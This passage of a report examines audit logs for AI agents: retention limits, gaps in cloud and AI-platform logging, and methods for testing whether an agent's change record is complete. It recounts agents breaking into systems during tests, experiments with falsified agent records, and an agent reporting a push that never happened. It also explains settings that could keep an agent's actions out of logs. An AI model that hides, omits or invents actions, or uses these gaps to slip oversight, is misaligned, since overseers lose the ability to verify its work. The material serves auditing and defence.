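AWS, Google and Microsoft set some of these retention periods themselves. Customers can't shorten the retention period for CloudTrail event history, the "_Required" log bucket or the Azure activity log. Google also prevents Workspace administrators from deleting log entries, including those from its AI assistant Gemini, or changing how long they are kept. A company therefore can't hide what its agent did in Workspace by making the log expire early.

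Retention is easier to shorten for the logs that cover most of an agent's work in Google Cloud and Microsoft 365. Google Cloud lets customers set the retention of an adjustable log bucket from 1 to 3,650 days. According to Microsoft, a Purview administrator with the right licence can override the default with a policy that keeps entries for as little as 7 days, and can limit that policy to certain users or activities. If an administrator applied a 7-day policy only to the account "archive-agent", a week after each task the log would still contain the bookkeeper's changes but not the agent's.

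This kind of gap is hard to detect afterwards because Purview fixes an entry's retention period when it adds the entry to the log. If an administrator creates the 7-day policy in June and deletes it in July, the June entries still expire after a week. An auditor who lists the policies in September will find nothing unusual. To detect the gap, the auditor would need a record of the policy changes or a copy of the agent's entries saved before they expired.

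### How much of a task is still in the log

A long task can outlast part of its own log, because the entries for its first days expire before those for its last. Let *L* be the length of the task in days, *D* the number of days between its end and the examination of the log, and *R* the retention period. If the agent spreads its actions evenly over the task, the share of entries that survive is:

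(*R* − *D*) ÷ *L*

A result below 0 means that nothing survives, and a result above 1 means that everything does. The formula follows from the entries' ages on the day of the examination, when the newest is *D* days old and the oldest is *D* + *L* days old. The service has deleted everything older than *R* days, so the remaining entries are between *D* and *R* days old and cover *R* − *D* of the task's *L* days.

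For a task of 20 days that someone examines 84 days after it ended, the results are:

| Retention | Calculation | Share that survives | Last day on which the log is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | (7 − 84) ÷ 20 = −3.85 | 0% | None |
| 30 days | (30 − 84) ÷ 20 = −2.7 | 0% | 10 days after the task |
| 90 days | (90 − 84) ÷ 20 = 0.3 | 30% | 70 days after the task |
| 180 days | (180 − 84) ÷ 20 = 4.8 | 100% | 160 days after the task |
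| 400 days | (400 − 84) ÷ 20 = 15.8 | 100% | 380 days after the task |

The last column is *R* − *L*. With 7-day retention, the log of this task is never complete because the first entries expire while the agent is still working. Even on the day the task ends, only 35% of the entries are left.

The 30% in the third row consists of the most recent entries, so it is not a random sample. Suppose the agent creates 200 Azure resources, 10 a day for 20 days. Eighty-four days after it finishes, the activity log has the 60 entries from the last six days and none of the 140 before that. An auditor who forgets about the retention limit could accuse the agent of inventing 140 resources. The log may also have only part of a resource's history. If the agent created a test database on day 2 and deleted it on day 18, the log shows the deletion but not the creation.

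In real tasks, agents rarely make changes at an even rate. An agent that creates most of its resources in the first week and then adjusts them will lose more of its log entries than the formula predicts, because the oldest entries are deleted first. For a task that takes an hour, in practice either all of the entries are lost or none are.

*D* should end when someone saves a copy of the log, not when someone reports a problem. In the Azure example, another 5% of the entries are lost for each day of delay after day 84, and after six days none are left. A firm that receives a warning should therefore export the log before checking whether the warning is true. AWS lets customers download event history in files of up to 200,000 events.

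### How long agent incidents took to surface in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

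| Date in Australia | Days since the break-in | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's security team sees the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency takes the portal offline |
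| 18 September | 91 | The team is still reviewing logs |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date in the United States when the agent got in. Measured in a single time zone, the gap is just under 83 days. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day, which added another day and a half.

The tabled documents, as Information Age describes them, don't identify the logs that Services Australia reviewed or how far back they went. With a default retention period of 30 days, log entries would have expired on 19 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI is known to have documented the incident, so even a prompt email in August would have come too late. With a default of 90 days, entries would have lasted until 17 September. They would still have existed when the agency opened the email, but would have been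 gone by the 18th unless the team had saved them.

OpenAI found the break-in in its own records while reviewing billions of agent runs. Its email said the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. It also said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The email amounts to an agent change record compiled by the agent's developer. Services Australia's team checked whether it was complete by searching the logs to make sure that the agent's activity was "limited to what was in their notification".

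Two points on that list are disputed or were still unresolved when they became public. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts the email on credentials, at least in its headline. Tom's Hardware reports that Services Australia spoke of the agent writing files (plural) to an internal server, and that this was still under investigation. The portal's own logs could help with both questions if they covered those actions and still went back to June.

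On 18 September, while the team was still reviewing logs, the agency told its minister that there was "currently no evidence" that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted patient records or credentials. Finding nothing would be strong evidence if the logs recorded every read on the server back to June. But if the logs had expired or never covered reads, the agency could truthfully have said the same thing whatever the agent had done.

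In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). When a victim learns of a breach only from someone else, how long it needs to have kept its logs depends on how quickly that party reports it. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a common reason for delay, but the victim's log entries may expire in the meantime.

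OpenAI has since shown that it can alert victims much faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. With that much notice, a victim who acted promptly could still save the entries from a log kept for only 7 days.

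Other incidents fall between these two. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it from 11 to 13 July. The victim noticed first in this case, as OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A breach in April was between 91 and 120 days old by then. The victim may have heard privately before the announcement, but if not, a 90-day log would no longer have covered the breach.

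Some delays may turn out to be longer. OpenAI is reviewing tests by its agents back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It has already informed more than 100 organisations of incidents with its agents. If, on the day of Kwon's testimony, 6 October 2026, the company had found a break-in from November 2025, the victim would have needed log entries 310 to 339 days old. Of the logs in the first table, only Google Cloud's "_Required" bucket and the one-year entries in Purview Premium go back that far.

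These figures cover only incidents that somebody found, so they don't measure how long the rest will stay hidden. They also concern break-ins by agents that outsiders were testing. A company that checks its own agent can compare the records the same day. Its problem is mistakes that nobody has reason to look for. For example, it may not notice that a contract was deleted until the contract comes up for renewal.

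### A US rule of 30 months

The US government has required its own agencies to keep logs for much longer. In August 2021, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-21-31. It required agencies to keep most types of log, including those from cloud services, for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them at once, and then for another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search. Agencies also had to give CISA and the FBI relevant logs on request.

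Keeping logs for thirty months would have covered every incident described above, and would preserve the full record of a 20-day task for more than two years after it ended. The defaults in the first table are all much shorter. An agency has to export CloudTrail event history and the Azure activity log within 90 days, and Google's Data Access entries within 30 days unless it has extended the bucket's retention. If the export fails and nobody notices for four months, the agency loses part of the record that the memorandum requires it to keep.

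The memorandum set out four levels of logging, from "not effective" to "advanced", and gave agencies two years to reach the highest. GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had missed the August 2023 deadline, and that 17 of them were still at the lowest level. Agencies told GAO they lacked staff and had technical difficulties with logging. The levels measure more than retention, so an agency at the lowest one may still have kept some logs for 30 months. The count is also three years old. Still, a written rule was not enough to get most of these agencies to produce the logs it required, even with their large security budgets.

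### The EU AI Act's six months

The EU AI Act sets a shorter period and applies it to the AI system's own logs rather than to those of the cloud service. Three articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its name, to keep these logs for at least six months.
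- Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Providers and deployers only have to keep the logs under their control. If an agent runs on its developer's servers and the developer stores the logs, the firm using the agent may have none to keep. Both articles require a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so six months is a minimum. A system whose errors take a year to surface would arguably need a longer period.

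The duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that archives invoices would normally fall outside that class. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. OpenAI's internal model was at that stage when it entered the Medicare portal.

Article 12 also does not require an entry for every action, only for events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. A provider could comply with a log that records each credit decision but not each file the system changed while making it. Such a log would be useful to someone contesting a decision but of little use for checking a list of changes.

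The EU's logging duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until those dates, the six-month retention period is a guide to what lawmakers consider reasonable, not an obligation. For a 20-day task, it leaves about 160 days to examine a complete log, which would have been enough for the Medicare case but not for a breach from November 2025.

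### The case for deleting logs sooner

Keeping logs longer costs money, and searching them can cost more than storing them. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of its own data for incidents, using some 7,000 dedicated processors. Few companies have that much data, but a small security team faces a similar problem when it has to search three years of entries instead of three months.

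An agent's changes alone take up little log storage. The 5,490 data events from the AWS catalogue task take up about 8.2 megabytes. If the agent repeated the task every hour for a year, the events would take up about 72 gigabytes, or between 7 and 14 gigabytes after compression.

Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping logs for a long time. An audit log records which employee opened which message or file and when, often with a network address that suggests where they were. An employer can use a year of these entries to reconstruct an employee's working days, sick leave and contacts with a union representative or a lawyer. An intruder who obtains the log learns the same things, and also which accounts and files are worth attacking.

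The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose (data minimization) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't override these rules, because it applies only where other law, in particular on data protection, doesn't provide otherwise. A firm would find it hard to justify keeping every log for ten years in case it might be useful.

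But the regulation sets no number of days, and the purpose of keeping logs can justify a longer period or a shorter one. A firm that keeps logs to check what its agents changed needs them for as long as errors in those changes usually take to be found. On the evidence of 2026, 30 days is too short and 90 may be too. A firm that compares its agents' lists of changes with the log right after each task can justify a shorter period than one that waits for complaints.

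The conflict is also smaller if the agent has its own account. Its entries then mostly describe the behaviour of software, although file names and mailbox addresses can still identify people. In Google Cloud, a firm can route the agent's entries to a separate log bucket, keep them there for 400 days, lock the bucket against changes and let everyone else's entries expire after 30 days. In Purview, it can write a retention policy for the agent's account alone if that account is licensed for longer storage. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's account instead, the firm can't keep the agent's entries for a year without keeping hers too.

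## What the audit logs of AI assistants and agent platforms cover

Products that run AI agents keep their own logs, which can include details that a cloud log lacks, such as the prompt that led to a deletion. But many of these logs have the same limits as cloud logs. Microsoft logs its own assistants by default, while AWS and Google don't log many of agents' tool calls until the customer turns that logging on. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most detailed records only on certain business plans. Retention ranges from 30 days to six years.

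| Log | What the customer needs | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Purview, for Microsoft's AI products | Nothing more, if auditing is on | 180 days |
| Microsoft Purview, for other companies' AI products | Pay-as-you-go billing | 180 days |
| AWS CloudTrail, for calls to AI models | Usually nothing | 90 days |
| AWS CloudTrail, for calls to agents and their tools | A trail with data events on, at extra cost | Set by the customer |
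| Google Cloud, for calls to its agent tools | Data Access logging, possibly at extra cost | 30 days |
| OpenAI, for its coding agent Codex | A business plan, with users signed in through ChatGPT | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, for agents shared within a company | An Enterprise or Edu plan | Follows the company's ChatGPT settings |
| Anthropic, for agents on employees' computers | An Enterprise plan with the Compliance API on | 6 years |

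### Model calls and tool calls

AWS customers can call AI models through Bedrock and run agents with AgentCore, a set of services that includes Gateway, which connects agents to their tools. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* classifies the main operations for calling a model, InvokeModel and Converse, as management events, which CloudTrail logs by default. But AWS treats calls through Gateway and InvokeAgent, the operation that sends a request to an agent, as data events, which customers have to turn on logging for.

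If an agent calls a model 50 times and makes 45 tool calls through Gateway, CloudTrail by default logs all the model calls but none of the tool calls, even though only the tool calls could change the firm's data.

Even the model calls can be missing from the log. Bedrock accepts them at more than one address, and AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that calls to the "bedrock-mantle" address are data events, which AWS charges to log. If a developer switches an agent to that address, CloudTrail stops recording its model calls unless someone has turned on data event logging.

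AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* says that AWS redacts the contents of requests and responses, so turning on data events for Gateway adds little detail. An entry can show when a caller used the gateway, but not the arguments or the result. Anyone checking what changed still needs the log of the service the tool acted on.

Google offers functions of its cloud services to agents through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Google Cloud leaves these servers' Data Access logs off by default, and an administrator has to enable the DATA_READ type to turn them on. An administrator who enabled only DATA_WRITE, to record an agent's changes without its reads, would not get these entries.

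The service name in these entries ends in "/mcp", so a checker can tell that the request came through an MCP server, which suggests that an agent made it. If an agent calls the ordinary API instead, the log has no such marker.

### Prompts, arguments and files

When an employee asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to update a contract in Word, the audit entry includes her account, the time and the application. It also lists the files Copilot accessed and the type of access, such as "read" or "modify". If she used an agent that her firm built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, the entry can also include the agent's ID, name and version.

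Microsoft records only message IDs for Copilot prompts and answers. An auditor can therefore confirm from the entry that Copilot modified a contract, but not what the employee asked for or which clause changed. In 2025 there were also reports that some of Copilot's file reads left no audit entry.

Purview Audit (Standard) includes Copilot entries. For other companies' AI applications, Microsoft charges by the number of entries and records nothing until the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing. If a firm's staff use both Copilot and a rival assistant but the firm hasn't turned on this billing, the log could make it look as if they use only Copilot.

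OpenAI's logs cover more of what an agent does between the prompt and the answer. Employees can build shared "workspace agents" in ChatGPT and run them there or in Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the logged events, including the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, its use of memory, and its calls to connectors, which link it to outside services such as Google Drive.

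OpenAI logs the request for a connector call and its completion as separate events. If a run stops halfway, a request without a completion points to a change that may or may not have happened. It is less clear whether the entries include the arguments of each call, because OpenAI describes the stored data as metadata but also promises traces of every run. A firm can find out by having an agent make one known change and reading the exported entry.

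OpenAI exports these logs as files that nobody can alter, each covering about ten minutes. It aims to include 99% of events within 30 minutes, so a checker should wait at least that long before treating an entry as missing. As with CloudTrail, the same event can arrive twice, but its ID makes the duplicate easy to remove.

OpenAI's *Governance* describes Codex records that contain the text of prompts and responses, along with the user, time and model. Elastic, which makes log collection software, also lists tool calls among the Codex entries it can import. OpenAI keeps these records for up to 30 days and includes only users who sign in through ChatGPT. If a developer signs in with an API key instead, the agent can make the same changes without appearing in the records.

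Administrators can also retrieve a history of changes made through the Codex policy settings, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. An auditor could use this history to check which rules were in force on the day a task ran.

### Claude Cowork and the Compliance API

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can run on an employee's computer or on Anthropic's servers. In March 2026, Anthropic still excluded Cowork activity from its audit logs, data exports and Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* advised companies that needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

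Anthropic has since added Cowork and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced this as a beta for Enterprise customers, who can now retrieve a transcript of each covered session.

The older audit log, which Enterprise customers can download as a file covering the past 180 days, still has the gap. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists events such as sign-ins, invitations and new conversations, but no tool calls or Cowork activity.

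Customers on the cheaper Team plan can't retrieve the transcripts, but they can have Cowork send events to their own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes events that record each tool call and whether a person approved it. Cowork sends nothing until an administrator enters a destination, and current versions leave out prompts and tool arguments by default.

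A company can turn on those details for sessions started from the desktop app, but not for sessions started on the web or in the mobile app. Anthropic warns in *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

### What a Cowork transcript can confirm

For a session that runs on an employee's computer, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers. The transcript includes prompts, answers, tool calls and the text of tool results, but not Claude's reasoning, images or the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model). Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says the transcript covers the requests to Claude and Claude's output, "not what occurred on the device".

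Suppose an employee asks Cowork to sort 300 contracts into folders, and Claude writes a short program that moves them. The transcript contains the program and any text it printed. If the program printed only "done", a checker would have no record of the individual moves. If it printed one 60-byte line per file, the list would be 18,000 bytes. By default, Anthropic cuts off the text of a tool result after 10,000 bytes, so the list in the transcript would end partway through the 167th line. Anthropic marks the cut, and the checker can request up to about a megabyte of the text.

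The printed list would also come from the employee's computer, so Anthropic can record that the computer reported 300 moves but can't check that they happened. A company can observe what happens to the files more directly by running its own security monitoring inside the virtual machine where Cowork works. Anthropic offers this in beta for sessions on employees' computers, but not for those on its own servers.

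Anthropic can check whether Claude wrote the messages attributed to it. As a conversation continues, the program on the employee's computer sends the earlier parts back to Claude. If that history contains an answer that Anthropic can't match to one it captured, the transcript labels the answer unverified. This could expose a program that inserts a sentence the model never produced, as in Dai and colleagues' test of aider, but only if the program sends that sentence back to Claude.

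### Why a session may be missing

Sessions on employees' computers are captured only when the Compliance API is on. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the company's Primary Owner can turn it on or off, so most people who run agents can't change the setting. The API can't return sessions that ended before it was turned on.

Some sessions never appear even with the API on, including Claude Code sessions that use an API key or run through another company's cloud, such as Bedrock. Anthropic's *Compliance API* adds that a company using only Claude Console, the service for developers who build on Claude, can't retrieve transcripts. It gets only the Activity Feed, a list of events such as sign-ins and settings changes.

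If a checker asks for a particular session on an employee's computer and the API reports that it can't find it, there are four possible reasons:

- The session never existed.
- It belongs to an organisation that the checker's key can't read.
- The company had an agreement under which Anthropic stores no data from it.
- All of its content has passed the retention period.

The response is the same in each case, so it can't show that an agent invented a session.

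Anthropic keeps transcripts from employees' computers for six years by default, but for only 30 days if their employer has turned on the settings for US health data. The oldest parts of a session expire first, and a placeholder marks the missing start.

Sessions on Anthropic's servers have no default retention period, but the API stops returning a session once someone deletes it. For Claude Tag, an agent that employees can call in Slack, deleting the Slack channel also deletes the transcripts. Anyone who can delete the channel can therefore remove the record of what the agent did there, even if they have no control over Claude's settings.

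Deletions can also be hard to trace in the Activity Feed. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* notes that the feed gets no entry when a retention policy deletes a chat or project. Since 24 September 2026, entries about files, including those recorded earlier, have also lacked the file's name. A checker can look up the name by the file's ID only while the file exists. A firm that wants to know later which file an agent deleted has to save the names beforehand.

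A company can also lose records while copying them. If it collects new and updated sessions every hour, and each search covers only the time since the previous search began, it can permanently miss a session whose final activity Anthropic was still processing. Anthropic recommends extending each search a few minutes further back and removing the duplicates.

### Whose name appears in the log

If an agent works under an employee's account, the cloud log may attribute the agent's changes to the employee, as with the bookkeeper in the invoice job. The agent platform's log can help distinguish the agent's changes from the employee's, but only if it covers that session and a reviewer can match its entries to those in the cloud log.

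Cowork can visit websites through a browser on an employee's computer. Anthropic warns that this traffic appears to a website's operator to come from that computer, even if the employee is directing the session from her phone. If Cowork changes an order on a supplier's website, the supplier's log may contain her account and her computer's network address, as it would if she had changed the order herself.

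Logs reveal less about who requested a change when an agent uses a shared account. When someone calls an OpenAI workspace agent in Slack, Slack can't pause the run for them to sign in to each connected service, so the agent generally uses a shared connection or one that its builder set up. Suppose three colleagues ask such an agent to edit a price list in Google Drive, and the agent uses the builder's connection. Google's log would attribute all three edits to the builder, who may have had no part in them.

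To find out who asked for each edit, a checker would have to match Google's entries to OpenAI's records of the agent's runs. Timestamps may be enough to do this if the requests were an hour apart, but not if all three arrived within the same minute.

A user's name on a log entry doesn't prove that the user, or an agent they started, took the action. Anthropic notes that some processes it runs on a user's behalf, such as moving stored memories to a new system, currently appear in the Activity Feed under that user's name.

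### Separate identities for agents

A firm can avoid much of this confusion by giving each agent its own account and only the permissions it needs for its task. The cloud log then lists the agent's changes under the agent's name. The firm may also need to know who asked for a change, so the best entry identifies both the agent and that person.

| How the agent signs in | Name in the cloud log | What remains unclear |
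|---|---|---|
| With an employee's account | The employee | Whether she or the agent made the change |
| With an account that several agents share | The shared account | Which agent made the change, and who asked for it |
| With its own account | The agent | Who asked for the change |
| With its own identity, on behalf of a user | The agent and the user | Whether the user asked for that particular change |

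For some sessions on its servers, Anthropic records both the agent and the person who started the session. When Cowork runs a scheduled task there, the session belongs to an agent with its own ID, and a separate field identifies the person who started it, if Anthropic has recorded one. Filtering the session list by an employee's ID therefore leaves out all sessions that belong to agents, including those the employee started. To find them, an auditor has to retrieve the full list and look for the employee in the separate field.

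On AWS, CloudTrail records the caller's identity differently in Gateway's data events than in other data events, because the caller signs in with a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of data that identifies it. If a firm gives each agent a separate token, an auditor could use the entries to tell the agents apart, but may miss their identities by checking only CloudTrail's usual identity field.

These identities belong to different systems, so the agent ID in Anthropic's record won't automatically appear in Google's log. A firm can connect them by keeping a dated list of which agent used which cloud account. For Google Cloud Storage, it can also put the session's ID in the labels that the agent's program attaches to its requests. The log entry for a deleted invoice would then include the ID of the session in which the agent deleted it.

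The firm also needs a record of who created each agent's account and key, and that record can have gaps too. In early 2026, OpenAI lost audit log entries of 18 types from its API platform, including those for the creation and deletion of API keys and service accounts. It began restoring the entries on 22 February but could not recover some details because it no longer had the underlying data. A customer that relied on these entries to link a key to an agent may be unable to do so for that period.

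Even if the record is complete, an employee who can copy the agent's key can delete a file as "archive-agent". The firm should therefore keep the key where only the agent's program can use it, and log access to that location.

Giving an agent a separate account also makes the agent easier to leave out of the log, because Exchange, Google Cloud and CloudTrail all let administrators exempt a single account or role. An exemption can then omit only the agent's entries. If the agent used the bookkeeper's account, the exemption would omit her entries too, which someone might notice.

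## Testing the claim that an agent's change record is complete

A checker can't tell from an agent's change record alone whether the record is complete, so they need another record that would contain any change the agent left out. A cloud log can serve as that record only if it was recording file changes at the time and still has the entries.

### What makes a claim auditable

Under Zhao's method for testing such claims, a claim about an agent is auditable if someone specifies four things before reading any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A claim such as "our agent is safe" does not meet these conditions. The method borrows from professional assurance work, in which auditors check that suitable criteria and evidence exist before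 they accept a job.

Take a firm that says of its agent's change record: "this list holds every object the agent changed in bucket B in October". An auditable version might look like this:

| Element | The October claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Every object the agent creates, overwrites or deletes has a line on the list it submitted on 1 November |
| Actions and period | Changes to objects in bucket B from 1 to 31 October, in UTC |
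| Records and writers | The list, from the agent's harness; data events and the history of logging settings, from the cloud provider |
| Decision rule | One unlisted change by the agent contradicts the claim; support requires evidence that the log captured every change |

The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- CONTRADICTED means the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy.
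- SUPPORTED means there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every action complied.
- UNDECIDABLE means the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao's proofs about these verdicts use a simplified model in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its records but never invents any. The model also assumes that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those entries. A decision rule is sound if it never returns SUPPORTED for a false claim or CONTRADICTED for a true one.

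Real agents do invent changes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that one agent reported a push to a remote repository that its log didn't contain. This doesn't support any claim of completeness, since an agent that can invent entries as well as omit them is even less reliable. But an auditor shouldn't contradict a claim using only the agent's own entries, because those entries may be invented. In the October case, a contradiction would rest on the provider's entries.

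### Two possible Octobers with the same records

Zhao's same-records lemma shows that if an auditor's records would be identical whether or not an agent's change list is complete, a sound decision rule can only return UNDECIDABLE. For example, suppose an agent lists 4,250 objects that it changed in October. The list may be complete, or the agent may also have deleted a signed contract and left that out. If the auditor's records are the same in both cases, any decision rule must return the same verdict for both. SUPPORTED would be wrong if the agent deleted the contract, and CONTRADICTED would be wrong if the list is complete.

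The coverage corollary applies the lemma to any claim for which an unlisted action could have escaped every independent record the auditor reads. In that situation no sound rule ever returns SUPPORTED. The proof takes any history that fits the records:

1. If the claim is false in that history, SUPPORTED is wrong.
2. If the claim is true, add one unlisted change. The audited party omits it from its own records, and by assumption the independent records stay the same.
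3. The claim is now false, but the auditor reads the same records as before, so by the lemma the verdict must be UNDECIDABLE.

Signatures and hash chains can't show that a change record is complete, because they protect only the entries that the audited party hands over. If the agent made a deletion that was never listed, those entries would be the same, and every signature and hash would still verify. This is true even if an outsider holds a dated copy of the hashes.

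An outside copy is still useful for detecting tampering. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a design for a system that runs outside an agent's machine and decides what the agent may do. The system links its log entries in a hash chain, but someone with full access to the database could rewrite the whole chain so that it still verifies. The system can detect this only by comparing the chain with a copy of its latest hash stored elsewhere.

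A single reliable log entry for a change that the agent made but didn't list contradicts the claim that its change record is complete, even if most of the log is missing. Supporting the claim takes far more evidence.

### An outside log of 28 falsified runs

To show that integrity doesn't imply completeness, Zhao cites the 28 runs in which Dai and colleagues made aider falsify its own record. The hash chain flagged none of the falsifications, but a log the team kept outside aider exposed all 28.

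The outside log records messages between the harness and the model, processes that start on the machine, and files that change there. The team compared this log with aider's record in both directions to find replies missing from the record and invented sentences in it.

This test was easy because the team knew what it had falsified. In a harder test, it altered one item in each of 115 records from five harnesses and checked every record without using the original. The checks caught 109 of the alterations. For a further set of runs, the team fixed its rules before any records existed and caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented entries raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records in that set. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those records, in which SWE-agent had dropped real tool calls.

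Reading the records carefully was a poor substitute for checking them against the outside log. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of an earlier set of 115 altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals.

A log of messages can contain false information if the harness sends it to the model too. In another 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failing test results to passes before the model saw them, so the log of messages contained the false results. The outside log also recorded whether each test process ended in failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter. For bucket B, the closest equivalent is the storage service's own entry for a deletion, which doesn't depend on what the harness sent to the model.

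The experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a sandbox that the team controlled. They are good evidence that an outside log catches omissions from an agent's change record when it covers the omitted actions, but they don't show how often a cloud log, whose coverage depends on optional settings, would record an agent's actions.

### Action coverage rate and record fidelity

Nian and colleagues give exact formulas for the two measures they use to judge a record. The action coverage rate is:

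relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

Record fidelity averages the following share over every action in the record:

needed fields in the record ÷ all needed fields

In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 10 changes, and 8 appear in the log. A checker needs the operation, object, time, account and outcome to reconstruct a change. Six entries have all five fields, and the other two lack the object's name.

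- Action coverage rate: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%
- Record fidelity: (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 8 = 95%

The two entries without a name can't confirm any particular line on the agent's list, even though the fidelity score looks excellent. Nian and colleagues prove that if a record lacks a field that a policy depends on, no one can tell from the record whether an action met the policy, however many events the record contains. Zhao found this weakness in a draft internet standard for agent identity. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields don't include the arguments of an action, such as an email's recipient.

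The coverage rate is easy to calculate in an experiment, where the tester knows every action. Outside an experiment, the number of relevant actions is in dispute. By convention, the rate is 100% if no relevant action took place. An empty log's rate is therefore either 100% or 0%, and an auditor can't tell which from the log alone. The auditor can only calculate a list's coverage relative to another record, and should name that record next to the figure.

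### Bucket B with data events off

If the firm never turned on data events, the provider's log contains only management events for bucket B. The log has no entry for any of the 4,250 lines in the agent's list, and it would have none for the deleted contract either. The two versions of October therefore produce the same records, and the verdict is UNDECIDABLE.

The log can still support a narrower claim about settings. AWS and Google Cloud always record management events, so if the log shows no change to the bucket's access rules by the agent's account in October, the firm can say that the account didn't change them. These events don't record activity on the objects inside the bucket.

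### 4,250 entries against 4,262

Now assume that write events were on all month. The provider's log has 4,262 entries for changes in bucket B by the agent's account, 12 more than the agent's list. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent hid 12 changes. The auditor first removes duplicates and then matches the remaining entries with the list by object, operation and time:

| | Provider's log | Agent's list |
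|---|---|---|
| Entries at the start | 4,262 | 4,250 |
| Duplicates | 5 | 0 |
| Entries that match | 4,248 | 4,248 |
| Entries left over | 9 | 2 |

Five of the nine entries left over in the log are second writes to objects already on the list. These are consistent with the claim, which covers every object changed but not every change. Another entry is a request that the storage service refused, so it changed nothing. The remaining three are deletions of objects that aren't on the list.

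The verdict depends on these three deletions. If an employee could also have used the agent's account, the deletions are like the fourth email in Zhao's example, whose sender nobody could identify, and the October claim is UNDECIDABLE. If at least one deletion has a session ID that ties it to the agent, the claim is CONTRADICTED. The list covers 99.8% of the changes in the provider's log (4,248 of 4,256, excluding duplicates and the refused request), but a single omission is enough to contradict a claim that it includes every object.

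The agent may have invented the two changes on its list that have no match in the log. But if the bucket contains the two objects as the agent described them, either the log missed real changes or the agent used another account. In both cases, the log is a weaker test of whether the agent's list is complete.

Even without the three deletions, a match would not be enough for SUPPORTED. The auditor would also have to establish that no setting exempted the agent, that the agent had no other credential with write access to bucket B, and that the log lost no entries. Not all providers guarantee that their logs keep every entry. Microsoft has described its storage logs as "best-effort", and in September 2024 it lost other logs over several weeks. If the log could have dropped the entry for an unlisted deletion, the coverage corollary strictly rules out SUPPORTED.

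An auditor could state the assumption as "supported, provided that the log lost no entries". The agent's list helps test that assumption. The log has entries for 4,248 of the 4,250 listed changes, so it missed at most two of them, or about 0.05%. Random loss therefore seems rare. This reasoning doesn't apply to a deliberate exclusion, such as a filter on one folder, because the agent's team could leave the same folder off the list.

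### A log that covers part of the month

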